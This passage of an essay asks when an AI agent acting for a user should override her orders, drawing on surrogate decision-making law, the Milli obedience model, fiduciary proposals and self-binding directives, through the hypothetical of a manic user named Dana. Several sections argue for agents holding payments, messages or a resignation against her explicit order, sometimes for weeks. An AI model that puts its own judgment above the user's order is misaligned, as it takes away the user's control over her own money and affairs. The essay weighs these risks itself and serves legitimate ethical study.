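*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) also gives a mathematical argument against strict obedience. It compares a robot that always follows orders with one that works out what the human wants and acts on that. ("Robot" here means any autonomous system.) On each round the human orders one of several actions, and the robot takes either that action or another. The value of an action to the human depends on its features and on a list of weights, θ, which the human knows and the robot does not. The human also makes mistakes. The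 probability that the human orders an action rises with exp(value/β), where value is the action's value under θ. When β is near zero the human almost always orders the best action, and as β grows the orders become closer to random.

The inferring robot estimates θ from all the orders it has received and takes the action that scores highest under that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that if its estimate is the average of the possible weights, each counted in proportion to its probability given those orders, the robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one. This is because the ordered action is always among its options, so it disobeys only when it expects another action to be better. If Dana's agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the transfer will leave her 10 units of value worse off and a 20% chance that it will leave her 30 better off, the expected value is −2 and the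 agent keeps the money. If the chance of a gain rises to 30%, the expected value is +2 and the agent sends the money.

Full obedience is the best policy only when the human never errs. The more the human errs, the more the robot eventually gains by acting on its own estimate of what the human wants. But the gain also takes longer to appear, because the robot has to learn what the human wants from less reliable orders.

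All this assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that lacked features the human cared about. Those robots disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots whose models had superfluous features obeyed more than they had to, but still did better than the simply obedient robot. Dana may be resigning because of how her manager treated a colleague, a reason she has never typed anywhere. The agent's model would not include that reason, so the letter would look like a mistake to the agent.

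Milli and colleagues suggest a partial check for whether a robot's model is missing something. A robot that picks whichever weights make the orders so far most likely should agree with nearly any first order, because some set of weights will usually make that order the best one. So the robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and records how often it would have obeyed if it had relied on its estimate from a single order. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and no worse when they weren't.

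Mania poses a different problem for the model, which uses the same β for every order and treats mistakes as random. Dana's mistakes cluster in certain weeks and mostly run toward spending, so an agent that learned from a month of them might decide that she has always liked risk. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not err as tidily as their model assumes. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that until then designers must make sure robots "err on the side of obedience". Their conclusion gives only fairly weak support to this view of Dana's agent.

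### Which Dana?

Milli's robot is trying to find θ, which exists whether or not the robot finds it. There may be no such fact about what Dana would decide if she were well. In *What the patient would have decided*, Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) argue that the usual wording of substituted judgment is "indeterminate in content" because it does not specify how competent to imagine the patient, or what else to imagine about her outlook and circumstances. Broström lists several options. The surrogate could imagine the patient as she was when last competent, at her most capable, deciding in her characteristic way, or deciding under ideal conditions, with all the facts and time to think.

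These readings of "when well" can give different answers about Dana's resignation. Suppose that on the afternoon before the death in her family she meant to stay until she had another offer, but that five years ago, at her sharpest, she walked out of a job on principle with nothing lined up. She usually puts such decisions off. If she had all the facts, she would know whether an offer is coming, which she can't know tonight. It is also unclear how to treat the death. A Dana who has lost nobody isn't facing this decision, but feeling nothing after losing a close relative would hardly be normal for Dana when well.

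An older form of the worry concerns logic. If a stroke patient were competent, she presumably would not have had the stroke and would need no treatment, so asking what she would choose seems to miss the point. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* describes Barnbaum's reply, which is to imagine the world closest to the real one except that the patient can express her wishes. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, grant that a repair of this kind may remove the logical problem. It does not help much with Dana, who has no difficulty expressing her wishes. The agent has to imagine her in a different state of mind, and it still has to decide how much to change. If it removes the elation but keeps the sleeplessness and the sudden interest in this venture, the Dana it imagines might send half the money.

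People who recover raise a further complication. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, which is about children, separates the decision that a future adult would make if present now from the decision that this adult will later be glad of or regret. For Dana these come apart if the venture thrives. She would have refused to invest that night had she been well, and a year later she is annoyed with her agent for refusing. (She may also have changed in the meantime, which raises the problem of conflicts between earlier and later selves.)

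Even a clear answer may not deserve much weight. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) discusses a recent argument by the philosopher Brudney about two Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith rejects blood transfusions. One has been devout for decades. The other converted recently, is not very observant, and has belonged to several religions. Both would refuse a transfusion, but Brudney thinks the answer should nearly settle the matter for the first patient and may count for rather little for the second. The weight depends on how well the value fits the rest of the person's life, both over time and at any one time, and on how much the person has reflected on it and committed to it. By that measure, a rule that Dana has lived by for ten years should bind her agent more than a single remark she made after reading an article about fraud.

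### Wendler's revision

Phillips and Wendler would keep the question of what the patient would decide only as a rule of thumb. Instead, the surrogate should choose whatever best promotes the patient's "endorsed life", meaning the life that the patient valued. In their example, a patient who always refused injections now needs intravenous antibiotics. If she refused injections because her religion forbids invasive procedures, the surrogate should refuse the antibiotics too. If she refused them out of a fear of needles that she regretted and thought baseless, the surrogate should accept the antibiotics, although she would have said no. Another patient used to get angry under stress and make medical decisions without regard to his family, then apologize afterwards. His surrogate should take the family into account, because his apologies suggest that he valued doing so.

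This view suits someone whose capacity comes and goes, because she will have left a record of what she thought of her own decisions. If Dana spent the weeks after her last episode asking friends for her money back, the agent has evidence of regret that her spending alone would not show. The view also relies on values she really held, so the agent has less need to imagine a hypothetical Dana and decide what state of mind she would be in.

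The drawback is that there is often no single right answer. As Phillips and Wendler observe, people's values rarely settle which of five favorite restaurants to go to. When a competent person picks one, the choice counts simply because she made it. Dana's values likewise don't settle the choice whenever two options in her table are both maximal. If her values allow her either to back the venture or to keep the money, they give the agent no reason to refuse the order she gave at 3 a.m., which is the only thing left to break the tie.

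### What Dana's agent would do

In its most defensible form, the view lets the agent depart from an order only if the order clearly conflicts with values that Dana endorsed when well, and only after it has told her so. With the $18,000, the agent would remind her of her rule and look at her history. If she has never minded losing money on friends' businesses, it would wait the night and then send the money. If she has regretted every such payment, it would keep holding the money after that night. Her own rule lasts one night, but a manic episode can last a month, and an agent that asks what she would do if she were well would have the same reason to hold the money throughout. It could end up controlling her savings for weeks based on its own interpretation of her email.

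Whether to send the message to her former partner depends on similar evidence. The agent holds it until she is sober if she has written such messages before and been ashamed of them, and sends it if they still talk every week. If there is little evidence, it should probably ask once and then obey, as Milli and colleagues would advise. The resignation is harder to decide because even if Dana has been drafting the letter since spring, she might not have chosen this night to send it. Holding it for a few days would do her little harm in most jobs, but the agent would have almost no evidence of when she would want to send it.

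The view works better for matters on which Dana has given no order. Suppose she has sent her mother $200 on the first of every month for six years, always manually, and forgets during an episode. An obedient agent would do nothing, but one using substituted judgment would overrule no one by sending the $200, much as the English judges gave money to needy relatives.

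## The view that the agent should protect the person's interests

An agent that tries to decide as Dana would needs to know a good deal about her, and it may know very little about how she views drunken messages to a former partner. An agent that protects her interests can start with the easier task of comparing what is likely to happen to her if the message goes tonight with what is likely to happen if it waits until morning. It can do this even for a user who signed up last week or whose wishes contradict each other. If Dana wrote a rule in March and cancels it at 3 a.m. in June, both wishes are hers, but following one may harm her far more than following the other.

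The comparison matters most when nobody can undo a mistake. Suppose a bad transfer would lose Dana the whole $18,000, while an unnecessary overnight hold would cost her $500 in trouble and missed opportunity. If *p* is the probability that the transfer is a mistake, holding it is better on average whenever

*p* × 18,000 > (1 − *p*) × 500

This is true for any *p* above about 2.7%, so a slight suspicion is enough. But an agent that acted on suspicions of exactly that strength would delay about 36 people who knew what they were doing for each one it protected. The $500 also leaves out how much Dana minds a program overruling her. Someone, possibly not Dana, has to put a dollar figure on that, and a figure of $4,000 would raise the threshold to 20%.

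### The English checklist

Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists what a decision-maker has to consider before acting for someone who lacks capacity, or whom they reasonably believe to lack it, but it does not define best interests. A designer of AI agents could borrow most of the section.

The decision-maker cannot rely merely on a person's age, appearance, condition or behavior. Dana's agent could not hold the payment just because she has bipolar disorder and is typing fast at 3 a.m. It would have to consider all the relevant circumstances, which the Act limits to those the decision-maker knows about and could reasonably regard as relevant. An agent that can see Dana's bank balance should therefore take it into account, but it would not be at fault for missing a reason she had never mentioned.

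The decision-maker next considers whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, like the Code of Practice, favor waiting if the decision can be put off. Even if it can't, the prospect of recovery is likely to influence the decision. This consideration matters most in Dana's case. Until she recovers, the agent should prefer whatever leaves her the most to decide later. So it may hold the money, but it shouldn't write to the venture's founder to turn the offer down.

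The decision-maker must also encourage and help the person to take part in the decision as fully as practicable. An agent could show Dana how much the payment would leave in her account, or read the message back to her. Locking her out with a notice that she seems unwell would not meet this requirement.

The Act also requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she had capacity, and anything else she would be likely to weigh. The decision-maker must therefore consider what Dana wants at 3 a.m., even if she lacks capacity, as well as what she said when she was well. The Act specifically mentions written statements that a person made with capacity. According to the official notes, well-considered statements are likely to carry particular weight, so a page that Dana wrote after her last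 episode would count for more than a passing remark about large payments. But under the notes no factor on the list has automatic priority, so the list alone does not settle which of her wishes to follow.

Finally, where practicable and appropriate, the decision-maker should consult others, including anyone the person has named for the purpose, her carers, and anyone holding a lasting power of attorney (the English durable power). The notes exempt everyday choices, such as whether to watch television, but not a series of small decisions that add up to something significant, as forty $200 purchases in a week probably would. An agent has to be more careful about consulting people than a nurse would, because an email telling Dana's sister that Dana seems manic could do more damage than the purchases. That is a good reason to contact only people Dana has named.

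A decision-maker who has done all this, and reasonably believes the choice to be in the person's best interests, has complied with the section. A carer who met these conditions and held back the $18,000 would have done nothing wrong, even if the venture later made a large profit.

### Conroy's three tests

A list without weights leaves a lot to whoever applies it. The New Jersey Supreme Court tried to be more exact. Schreiber (1985), in *Matter of Conroy*, wrote the court's opinion on a request by the nephew of Claire Conroy, a bedridden woman of 84, to have her feeding tube removed. The court set out three tests for ending life-sustaining treatment, and restated them in *Matter of Peter by Johanning*:

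- **Subjective:** it is clear that this patient would have refused the treatment in these circumstances.
- **Limited-objective:** there is some trustworthy evidence that the patient would have refused, and the pain and suffering of life with the treatment markedly outweigh the pleasure, emotional enjoyment or intellectual satisfaction the patient can still get from it.
- **Pure-objective:** there need be no evidence of the patient's wishes, but the suffering must clearly and markedly outweigh the benefits, to the point where continuing treatment would be inhumane.

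The less a surrogate knows about the patient's wishes, the worse the patient's situation has to be before the surrogate can depart from the court's default of continued life. The English list has no such scale. Adapted to Dana, the scale would make her present order the default. The agent could hold the transfer if she had clearly wanted such payments held. With weaker evidence, it could do so only if the loss would hurt her badly, and with no evidence, only to prevent something like eviction. This is much stricter than the 2.7% rule. It would also let most drunken messages through, because the agent has little evidence of whether the user would want them held, and embarrassment is not serious enough to justify holding them without it.

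### From the patient's point of view

English judges have instead brought the person's own outlook into the idea of best interests. The leading decision is by Hale (2013), in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James*. David James, a musician in his late sixties, had spent months in critical care with severe brain damage. His hospital asked the court for permission to withhold three treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. The trial judge refused, partly because James still took pleasure in seeing his family. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. One of its judges thought James's wishes had to give way to his medical interests. Another would have assumed, if his wishes were in doubt, that he wanted what a reasonable person would want.

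Hale, with the agreement of the whole Supreme Court, rejected both approaches. James had died by then, and the court accepted that his decline after the trial justified the Court of Appeal's result. Hale wrote that the purpose of the test is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view." So Dana's agent would have to consider what the venture and the savings mean to her, as well as her bank balance.

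That is very close to substituted judgment, although the official notes describe the test as objective. Hale quotes the Law Commission, whose report led to the Act, as wanting "a strong element of 'substituted judgment'" in the test. The legal scholar John Coggon goes further in *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests*, arguing that values a patient endorses on reflection should carry the same weight whether or not she has capacity. He cites a 2015 case in which a judge let treatment end for Mrs N, who was minimally conscious, because continuing it would preserve her "in a manner I think she would regard as grotesque." American law mixes the standards too. Whitton and Frolik examined the guardianship statutes of 52 jurisdictions and found that 18 included some substituted judgment language, and most of those combined it with best interests. Six had only best interests, and 28 had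 no general standard.

There is still a difference, since for Hale the person's wishes need not prevail. "We cannot always have what we want," she writes, and this applies to people with capacity as well. A patient may refuse a treatment but cannot order a doctor to give one. Dana's order looks a bit like a demand for treatment, because she wants her agent to act rather than leave her alone.

But a doctor who declines to prescribe a drug relies on medical training, and Dana's agent has no comparable expertise in what her money should be used for. The agent also has access to her account only because she granted it.

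### Only when nobody can know?

Johnson and Cerminara (2025), in *Best Interests and Decisions to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Treatment*, think even the English version of the best-interests standard gives decision-makers too much room to overrule people. In *W v M*, relatives testified that M had said many times she would not want to live in a completely dependent condition. The court kept her feeding tube in place because she had never specifically considered having it withdrawn if she were minimally conscious. American courts have been just as demanding. Days before the accident that injured his brain, Robert Wendland told his wife, "Don't let that happen to me." After the accident, he repeatedly pulled out his feeding tube. A California judge strongly suspected he would have wanted to die, but found the evidence too inexact.

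Courts that demand this much precision end up applying best interests to people whose wishes are fairly well known. Johnson and Cerminara would reserve the best interests standard for patients whose views are entirely unknown and unknowable. In all other cases, they would have the surrogate work from the inexact things people say. An agent that ignored Dana's remark about large payments because she never defined "large" would make the same mistake as the courts.

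On that view, the best-interests standard would have almost no role in Dana's life, since she can explain her views as soon as she recovers. But the agent has to act tonight, and it may be unable to find out what she thinks by then. The standard is easier to defend as a stopgap for the hours or weeks before she recovers than as a reason for refusing her once she can answer.

### Fiduciary duties for developers

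English law applies the best interests standard only to people who seem to lack capacity. Under several proposals from 2026, AI companies would have fiduciary duties, like those of a trustee or a lawyer, to look after the interests of all their users. Most of those users can decide for themselves, so the proposals need a response to the charge of paternalism.

In the Stanford policy brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) answer it mainly by keeping the duty narrow. They want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, but only within the task the user has delegated. An AI travel agent could not quietly book a more expensive affiliated hotel, but it would have no mandate to manage the traveler's life. For certain high-stakes actions, such as some in financial services, the company would also need the user's affirmative consent.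 This requirement would protect Dana from an agent that had misread her, but it would do little if the order itself were the mistake, because at 3 a.m. she would gladly consent.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson 2026) proposes an agent that would pay more attention to welfare. It would refuse to give advice on self-harm, and it would change its behavior toward a user who showed signs of psychological distress. Otherwise it would be an adviser and not a moral authority, so it could discuss vaping products while warning of the risks. Erickson would draw the line according to how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects anyone besides the user. But these examples mostly concern information, and an agent that warned Dana and then moved her money would be doing what an obedient agent does.

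Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the fullest account. Developers owe these duties, Lange argues, because they control systems that users come to rely on and cannot inspect, and because they design those systems to appear to act for the user. A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal details would normally qualify. There are four duties:

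| Duty | What the developer owes | How far it limits paternalism |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not to put its own interests above the user's | Rules out self-serving protection, but not sincere meddling |
| Care | Competent judgment, including monitoring for harms users can't see | Hardly at all, and the monitoring gives the developer more power |
| Candour | To disclose material facts and changes | Lets the user object or leave |
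| Good faith | To use its authority only for purposes the user could expect | Requires the user's authorization |

A company could satisfy the duties of loyalty, care and candour and still be thoroughly paternalistic. Lange imagines a developer who decides that users would be better off with an assistant that resists them more often. The developer announces and explains the change, and accepts that people will use the product less. But some users had set up their assistants to behave differently and never authorized the developer to act on its opinion of what is good for them, so it breaches good faith even if that opinion is right.

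Lange is writing about changes to a product, but the principle applies fairly well to a single order on a single night. If the agent already delayed large payments overnight when Dana signed up, she can't complain that the developer imposed the rule on her later. If the delay arrived in an update, Lange would want a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that left the choice to her. This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism. But the more the agent's power depends on what users have authorized, the less it can do for those who never considered the matter, and the best-interests standard seemed most useful for them.

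### The company's own interests

The main objection is that a company with its own interests, including engagement, would be judging Dana's interests. When Dana is awake at 3 a.m. and full of plans, she is likely to use the agent a lot, and an agent trained by its developer to keep her talking might well praise the venture. Lange regards this conflict as a breach of loyalty even if no harm follows. A trustee, for example, does wrong by investing trust money in a business she profits from, even if the business thrives.

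Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss Amazon's shopping agents, which can buy from other retailers within Amazon's app. Amazon does not tell users how these agents weigh its own products against the alternatives. A retailer that profits from its agent's sales has little reason to notice that a customer's spending has become manic.

Liability probably pushes the other way. A customer who loses her savings may sue, while one whose payment was held until noon will usually just complain. A company worried about lawsuits would therefore hold too many payments, and it could sincerely describe this as concern for its users. So Dana cannot correct for the company's bias by assuming its agent is always too eager or always too cautious.

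Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that disclosure is a remedy only for people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative to switch to. Dana has none of these during an episode. Lange would instead separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design how the system treats users, keep records of the reasons for decisions, and have independent reviewers check them.

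Defenders can add that doctors and lawyers also have conflicts of interest, which society manages without abolishing either profession. Erickson makes this reply to the worry that fiduciary design is infeasible. Lange is less confident, because a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas developers may be training their systems on the engagement figures that create the conflict. Lange concludes that a developer who can neither remove nor neutralize such a conflict has to stop the conflicted activity, so a company in that position should not be judging Dana's interests at all.

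An obedient agent can also serve the company's interests over Dana's. A retailer would profit from her mania if its agent did whatever she ordered. But outsiders can check much more easily whether an agent followed an order than whether it judged her interests well. The best protection may be to give the agent less to judge. If it can only delay an action, never substitute one of its own, and has to record its reason each time, Dana loses some time to a biased judgment but has evidence she can use later.

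### The transfer, the message and the letter

The agent would tell Dana that it was holding off on sending the $18,000, and might ask whether a smaller sum would keep her place in the venture. It would reconsider the next day. If she still seemed manic, it could keep holding the money, but once she regained capacity the decision would be hers, however poor the venture looked. A history of cheerfully backing friends would count heavily in favor of sending the money under the English version, but hardly at all under the strict one. Neither version would let her send next month's rent, even if the agent was fairly sure she would have risked it when well.

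The agent would hold the drunken message until morning without needing any record of past regrets, unless she was asking for a ride home.

An agent protecting her interests would hold the resignation for a few days, and could offer to draft a request for bereavement leave so that she could take time away and keep her salary. But the job might be making her miserable, and an agent that sees only the salary is likely to overrate the job.

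Dana sends her mother $200 each month but forgets during an episode. An agent that counted only benefits to Dana would have trouble justifying the payment. Under the English version, the agent could send the money, because the Law Commission expected a person's best interests to include "altruistic sentiments and concern for others."

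## The view that the user should decide in advance

Dana could settle many of these questions herself while she is well. She knows from earlier episodes how she behaves and how it harms her. If she writes down what her agent should do next time, the agent will have much less to work out about her wishes or her interests. She can also tell it to ignore what she says during the episode. Psychiatrists and lawyers have argued about such arrangements since the early 1980s. P, the former electrician who lost everything in his flat during one manic episode, has been asking for one for three years.

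### How a self-binding directive works

P's treatment comes too late. When an episode begins, his family often notices and tells his clinical team, but he resists treatment and seems to be in control. He usually doesn't meet the criteria for compulsory treatment until things are much worse. He wants doctors to detain him earlier, although he hates detention and expects it to be harrowing. Gergel and Owen propose a procedure that would let him arrange this.

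P would write the directive with a clinician while he is well. The clinician checks that he has the capacity to judge his future treatment needs and that nobody is pressuring him, and recommends a treatment based on his earlier episodes. This works for bipolar disorder because people can fully regain capacity between episodes. Gergel and Owen would not give relatives a formal role in drafting or enforcing the directive. A relative may push him into making one, may not understand the illness, and may be the person he rages against when manic.

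P then lists his signs of an approaching episode, which include fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", travelling and talking about philosophical questions. Many healthy people do several of these things, so he can also specify how many must appear before the directive applies.

Once enough signs appear, the team offers P the treatment that he and the clinician agreed on. If he refuses it, assessors immediately examine whether he has the capacity to decide about treatment, and they must use the directive to do so. This could make a real difference because a manic person can be lucid and persuasive in a single interview, and the directive contains P's own account, written while he had capacity, of what such talk has led to before. If the assessors find that he lacks capacity, the hospital detains him and treats him as the directive recommends, unless new clinical information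 justifies a change. A tribunal or court oversees the treatment as usual and checks that the doctors are respecting the directive. P can also include non-binding guidance on how long treatment should last, what to try if the first treatment fails, and how to tell that he has recovered.

P can revoke the directive whenever he has capacity. He can't revoke it when he lacks capacity, because he wrote it to overrule the refusals he would give during an episode. A mistaken assessment of his capacity could therefore keep him bound when he should be able to revoke the directive, or release him too early. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) reports that people interviewed in Germany raised both dangers and suggested having more than one psychiatrist assess capacity.

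Potthoff and colleagues distinguish this instrument from two milder ones, the ordinary psychiatric advance directive and the joint crisis plan.

| | Who writes it | Consents in advance to forced admission or treatment | Designed to survive a refusal in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary psychiatric advance directive | The person, alone if they like | No | No |
| Joint crisis plan | The person and the treatment team | No | No |
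| Self-binding directive | The person and the treatment team | Yes | Yes |

People often write the milder documents because they hope staff will use less force. P wants staff to use force sooner because he thinks it will prevent the worst of the damage.

### What the law allows

Dutch law has allowed self-binding directives since 2008. Patients' organizations had asked for them because liberal reforms in 1994 had made it hard to get compulsory treatment before the risk was immediate. Gergel and Owen discuss one directive that let doctors detain and treat a woman with bipolar disorder for six weeks if she showed at least two of eight signs. The signs included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner, buying presents, neglecting herself and a "basic rejecting attitude".

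She had to have capacity when she wrote the directive. But as Gergel and Owen read the Dutch rules, nobody had to find that she had lost capacity before enforcing it. On that reading, a woman who bought presents and had friends to dinner in December could have met her own criteria for six weeks in hospital. Other safeguards made that unlikely, but they also made the directives so laborious that few people used them. The Dutch replaced the statute in 2020 with one that still provides for self-binding.

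In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)*, a model statute that states can adopt with or without changes. An optional provision, which the drafters call a "Ulysses clause", lets a person specify a psychiatric event in a mental health care directive and give up the right to revoke the directive while that event lasts. The event can be as broad as "an acute mental health crisis" or as narrow as refusing a particular drug while having a particular symptom.

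An ordinary health-care instruction under the Act requires no formalities and can be oral. A Ulysses clause requires a separate signed document and two adult witnesses in the same room. The witnesses must attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the person understood the clause and chose it freely. No clinician has to take part. The Act presumes that the signer has capacity, so the witnesses are the main check.

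The clause is weaker than its name suggests, because it stops a patient from canceling the directive but doesn't put the directive into force. Before the directive takes effect, a professional must normally examine the patient and find that she lacks capacity. If she objects, she counts as having capacity until another professional or a court confirms the finding, unless she needs a prompt decision to avoid imminent death or serious harm to her health. Section 3(b) also preserves the right of anyone with capacity to make their own health-care decisions, whatever directives they have written. So a patient who still has capacity may be unable to cancel her directive but free to refuse the treatment it calls for.

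The clause protects a directive in the days before anyone has examined the patient. The Act already prevents her from revoking it after professionals have found that she lacks the capacity to do so. Without the clause, however, she could revoke it early in an episode, and a doctor who found a week later that she lacked capacity would have no directive to follow.

The Act still appoints nobody to decide whether the specified event is happening. It also defines capacity mainly as understanding the nature and consequences of a decision, and does not separately require appreciation, the ability mania most often impairs. An assessor who read the definition narrowly might find that a fluent manic patient had capacity, and the directive would then fail for the patients who need it most.

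Under the Act, a surrogate can consent to the person's admission to a psychiatric facility only if the directive specifically authorizes it, and only up to the number of days the directive allows or the state's limit for guardians, whichever is less. Professionals who follow a Ulysses clause in good faith are immune from liability, though they may refuse to give care that falls below accepted standards.

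At least three states have adopted the Act. Delaware adopted it in 2024 with the Ulysses clause (Delaware General Assembly, *DE SB309*, 2024). Utah was second, but the section on mental health directives in the Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* omits the clause. Oklahoma's governor approved a version in May 2026 that takes effect in July 2027, according to BillTrack50's *OK HB1687*. A Hawaii bill, *A Bill for an Act Relating to Health Care* (Hawaii Legislature, 2026), includes the clause and bars relatives and heirs from acting as witnesses.

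Washington State has its own, older statute, chapter 71.32 of its code, which lets people choose whether they will be able to revoke their directive while incapacitated. If someone gave up that right and consented in advance to a hospital stay, a hospital can admit them over their objection once two professionals agree that they are incapacitated. The stay can last at most 14 days, and the patient can ask a court for release. The Washington State Hospital Association's bulletin *Change of Law* describes later amendments that let people use a notary and opened the directives to those aged 13 to 17.

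English law has had little to offer P. As Gergel and Owen explain, a binding advance decision can only refuse treatment, and he wants to request it. A statement of his wishes isn't binding. He could appoint an attorney to make health decisions, but mental health legislation takes over when treatment involves detention. The Mental Health Act 2025 for England and Wales adds advance choice documents, in which people record their wishes and decisions about psychiatric care while they have capacity. Clinicians must take these into account. P could use one to describe his early signs, but it wouldn't by itself authorize his detention, and the Act raises the level of harm that detention requires.

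### The argument from mania

Writers on self-binding often compare it to the ways people guard against their own weak will. One person opens a Christmas savings account that charges a penalty for early withdrawals, and an academic brings his wife to the faculty party so that he will drink and flirt less. Gergel and Owen think these comparisons mislead. The saver and the academic feel the conflict at the time, and someone could talk them out of giving in. P feels no conflict when he is manic. As he puts it, "you think that you are well", and everyone else seems to have the diagnosis wrong. Someone else therefore has to act, and after about twenty admissions P is well placed to tell them when and how.

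His consent is also unusually well informed, because he has been through both mania and compulsory treatment many times. Most patients agree to a treatment they have never had, for a condition that may be new to them. Kay Jamison, an American psychologist with bipolar disorder, drew on similar experience after surviving an overdose she took in a severe episode. She wrote an agreement requesting hospital admission and electroconvulsive therapy in any such episode, even if she was unwilling.

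Opponents worry that a self-binding directive violates the patient's autonomy. Gergel and Owen reply that refusing to let P write one, in order to protect his decisions, also overrides a decision he made with capacity. He will probably face compulsory treatment whether or not the law allows a directive, but with one, treatment would start earlier and on terms he had helped to set.

Gergel and Owen have a less complete answer to the worry about pressure. They accept that a patient may agree to whatever a doctor suggests because the doctor could have him detained anyway, but point out that patients without a directive face the same threat. Even so, a signature obtained under such a threat could expose P to more compulsory treatment than he would otherwise have faced. They also acknowledge that drafting takes staff time. It has to happen while the patient is well, when services usually allow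 the least time for seeing a doctor.

Their proposal may also give P less than he is asking for. He wants to go to hospital "even if I seem to still have some control". But Gergel and Owen insist that anyone with capacity must be free to revoke, so if the assessors find on the third day of an episode that P still has capacity, he can cancel the directive and go home. The directive gets him an earlier assessment with better evidence, but earlier treatment only if he has already lost capacity. Assessors could treat the signs he listed as nearly conclusive evidence that he has lost it, but then the capacity test would protect him very little. Mania usually comes on gradually, so there may be several days when nobody can say whether he still has capacity.

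Removing the capacity test, as the Dutch rules seemed to do, would solve P's problem. It would also partly satisfy the UN disability committee, which doesn't want a directive to take effect only after a finding of incapacity, though the committee would still object that P could not cancel the directive. But removing the test would allow doctors to detain people who have capacity, and that requires a different justification.

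### Binding someone who still has capacity

If Dana has lost capacity by 3 a.m., someone may have to decide for her, and her directive records what she wanted. Following it would not overrule a decision that the law would treat as hers.

If Dana still has capacity, her directive conflicts with a later decision that is just as valid in law, and the later decision usually takes precedence. A patient who signed a consent form on Monday can refuse the operation on Tuesday, and under agency law Dana can dismiss a human agent whatever they agreed beforehand. Binding her to the directive while she has capacity requires explaining why her earlier decision should count for more than her present one.

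Standing and Lawlor (2019) argue in *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* that an earlier decision can deserve priority over a later one because competence comes in degrees. If competence were scored out of ten, with a pass mark of five, Dana might sign her directive at nine and try to cancel it at six. The law would treat her as having capacity both times and follow her later decision, even though she was less competent when she made it. Standing and Lawlor have in mind people with severe episodic illness who have spiraled before. They would make the restrictions temporary and let the person change or cancel the contract later.

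It is hard to deny that someone who is becoming manic can be noticeably worse at deciding things without yet being incapable of it. But the threshold for capacity exists so that people who decide well enough don't have to justify themselves to anyone, even though some of them decide better than others. If a decline that left someone above the threshold were enough to overrule them, then tiredness, grief or getting older could give their earlier decisions power over later ones. Standing and Lawlor avoid most of this problem by requiring a contract, which limits that power to people who asked for it. But then the contract provides much of the justification that degrees of competence were supposed to provide.

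Competence is also only part of what makes a decision good. At 3 a.m. Dana may have read the venture's accounts, which didn't exist when she wrote her directive, so she could be deciding less competently with better information. And nobody can measure the difference between a six and a nine with much confidence. (Whether the Dana who signed is even entitled to rule the later one is a further question, about identity over time.)

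### The objection from borderline personality disorder

Borderline personality disorder involves rapid changes of emotion, recurrent crises and impulsive acts that often include self-harm. People with it usually keep their decision-making capacity, even in a crisis, but some still ask for a kind of Ulysses contract. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) rejects such contracts. In Stockholm, a patient sometimes comes to an emergency unit and agrees to stay only if the doctors detain her, because she fears she will otherwise give in to a suicidal impulse. Swedish law doesn't provide for this, but most of the psychiatrists in two earlier studies by Lundahl and colleagues recognized the practice.

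Lundahl and colleagues accept compulsory care if there is sufficient reason to think the patient lacks capacity and the care will help her. They argue that neither is certain enough here, and that her earlier request doesn't make up for the uncertainty. Once she changes her mind, staff may have to restrain and medicate an adult who is probably competent and is telling them to stop. The staff are responsible for this even if she asked for it the day before.

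Supporters of such contracts often reply that the contract expresses what the patient really wants. Lundahl and colleagues object that this assumes what it needs to prove. A patient's destructive wish can be as much her own as a prudent one, and people change their minds, so a patient bound by an old wish may become "a prisoner of her previous self". Other supporters argue that brain processes deprive the patient of free will in a crisis. Lundahl and colleagues point out that if this justified detaining her, it would justify detaining anyone, since everyone's choices depend on brain processes.

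The medical case for these contracts is weak too. Clinical guidelines advise against hospital stays of more than a few days for this group, and Lundahl and colleagues find no evidence that admission protects these patients from suicide. They also worry that a patient whose doctors take over in every crisis won't learn to get through one herself. They cite research linking emergency visits and earlier admissions to a higher risk of later suicide. This evidence is weaker, because the patients most at risk are likely to be in hospital most often and the research didn't look specifically at compulsory care.

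None of this is a direct objection to P's directive. Lundahl and colleagues take no position on other diagnoses, and they allow that self-binding may be justified in mania because people lose capacity. Gergel and Owen would let anyone with capacity cancel their contract. The two papers mostly agree about when a contract may override a refusal. The main disagreement is with Standing and Lawlor, and with the Dutch rules as Gergel and Owen understood them.

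### What Dana could ask of her agent

If Dana made her rule about large payments impossible to cancel at night, it would bind her on many nights when she had full capacity, which is harder to justify on the reasoning above.

But the objections to binding competent people are mostly about locked wards and forced medication. An agent that holds Dana's payment overnight only declines to send it for her until morning. She can still go out, complain, or log in to her bank and send the money herself. Lundahl and colleagues concede that even a detention lasting until the next day may not have the harmful effects they describe, and a delayed bank transfer is far milder. A short hold that she asked for seems easy to defend, whether or not she has capacity when it takes effect.

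If Dana wanted a longer hold that kept her savings out of reach for a whole manic episode, the agent might be withholding them for a month, and she could have the capacity to decide about them for part of that time. Gergel and Owen would want a capacity assessment before anyone enforced the hold, but a clinician is unlikely to be available to make one at 3 a.m.

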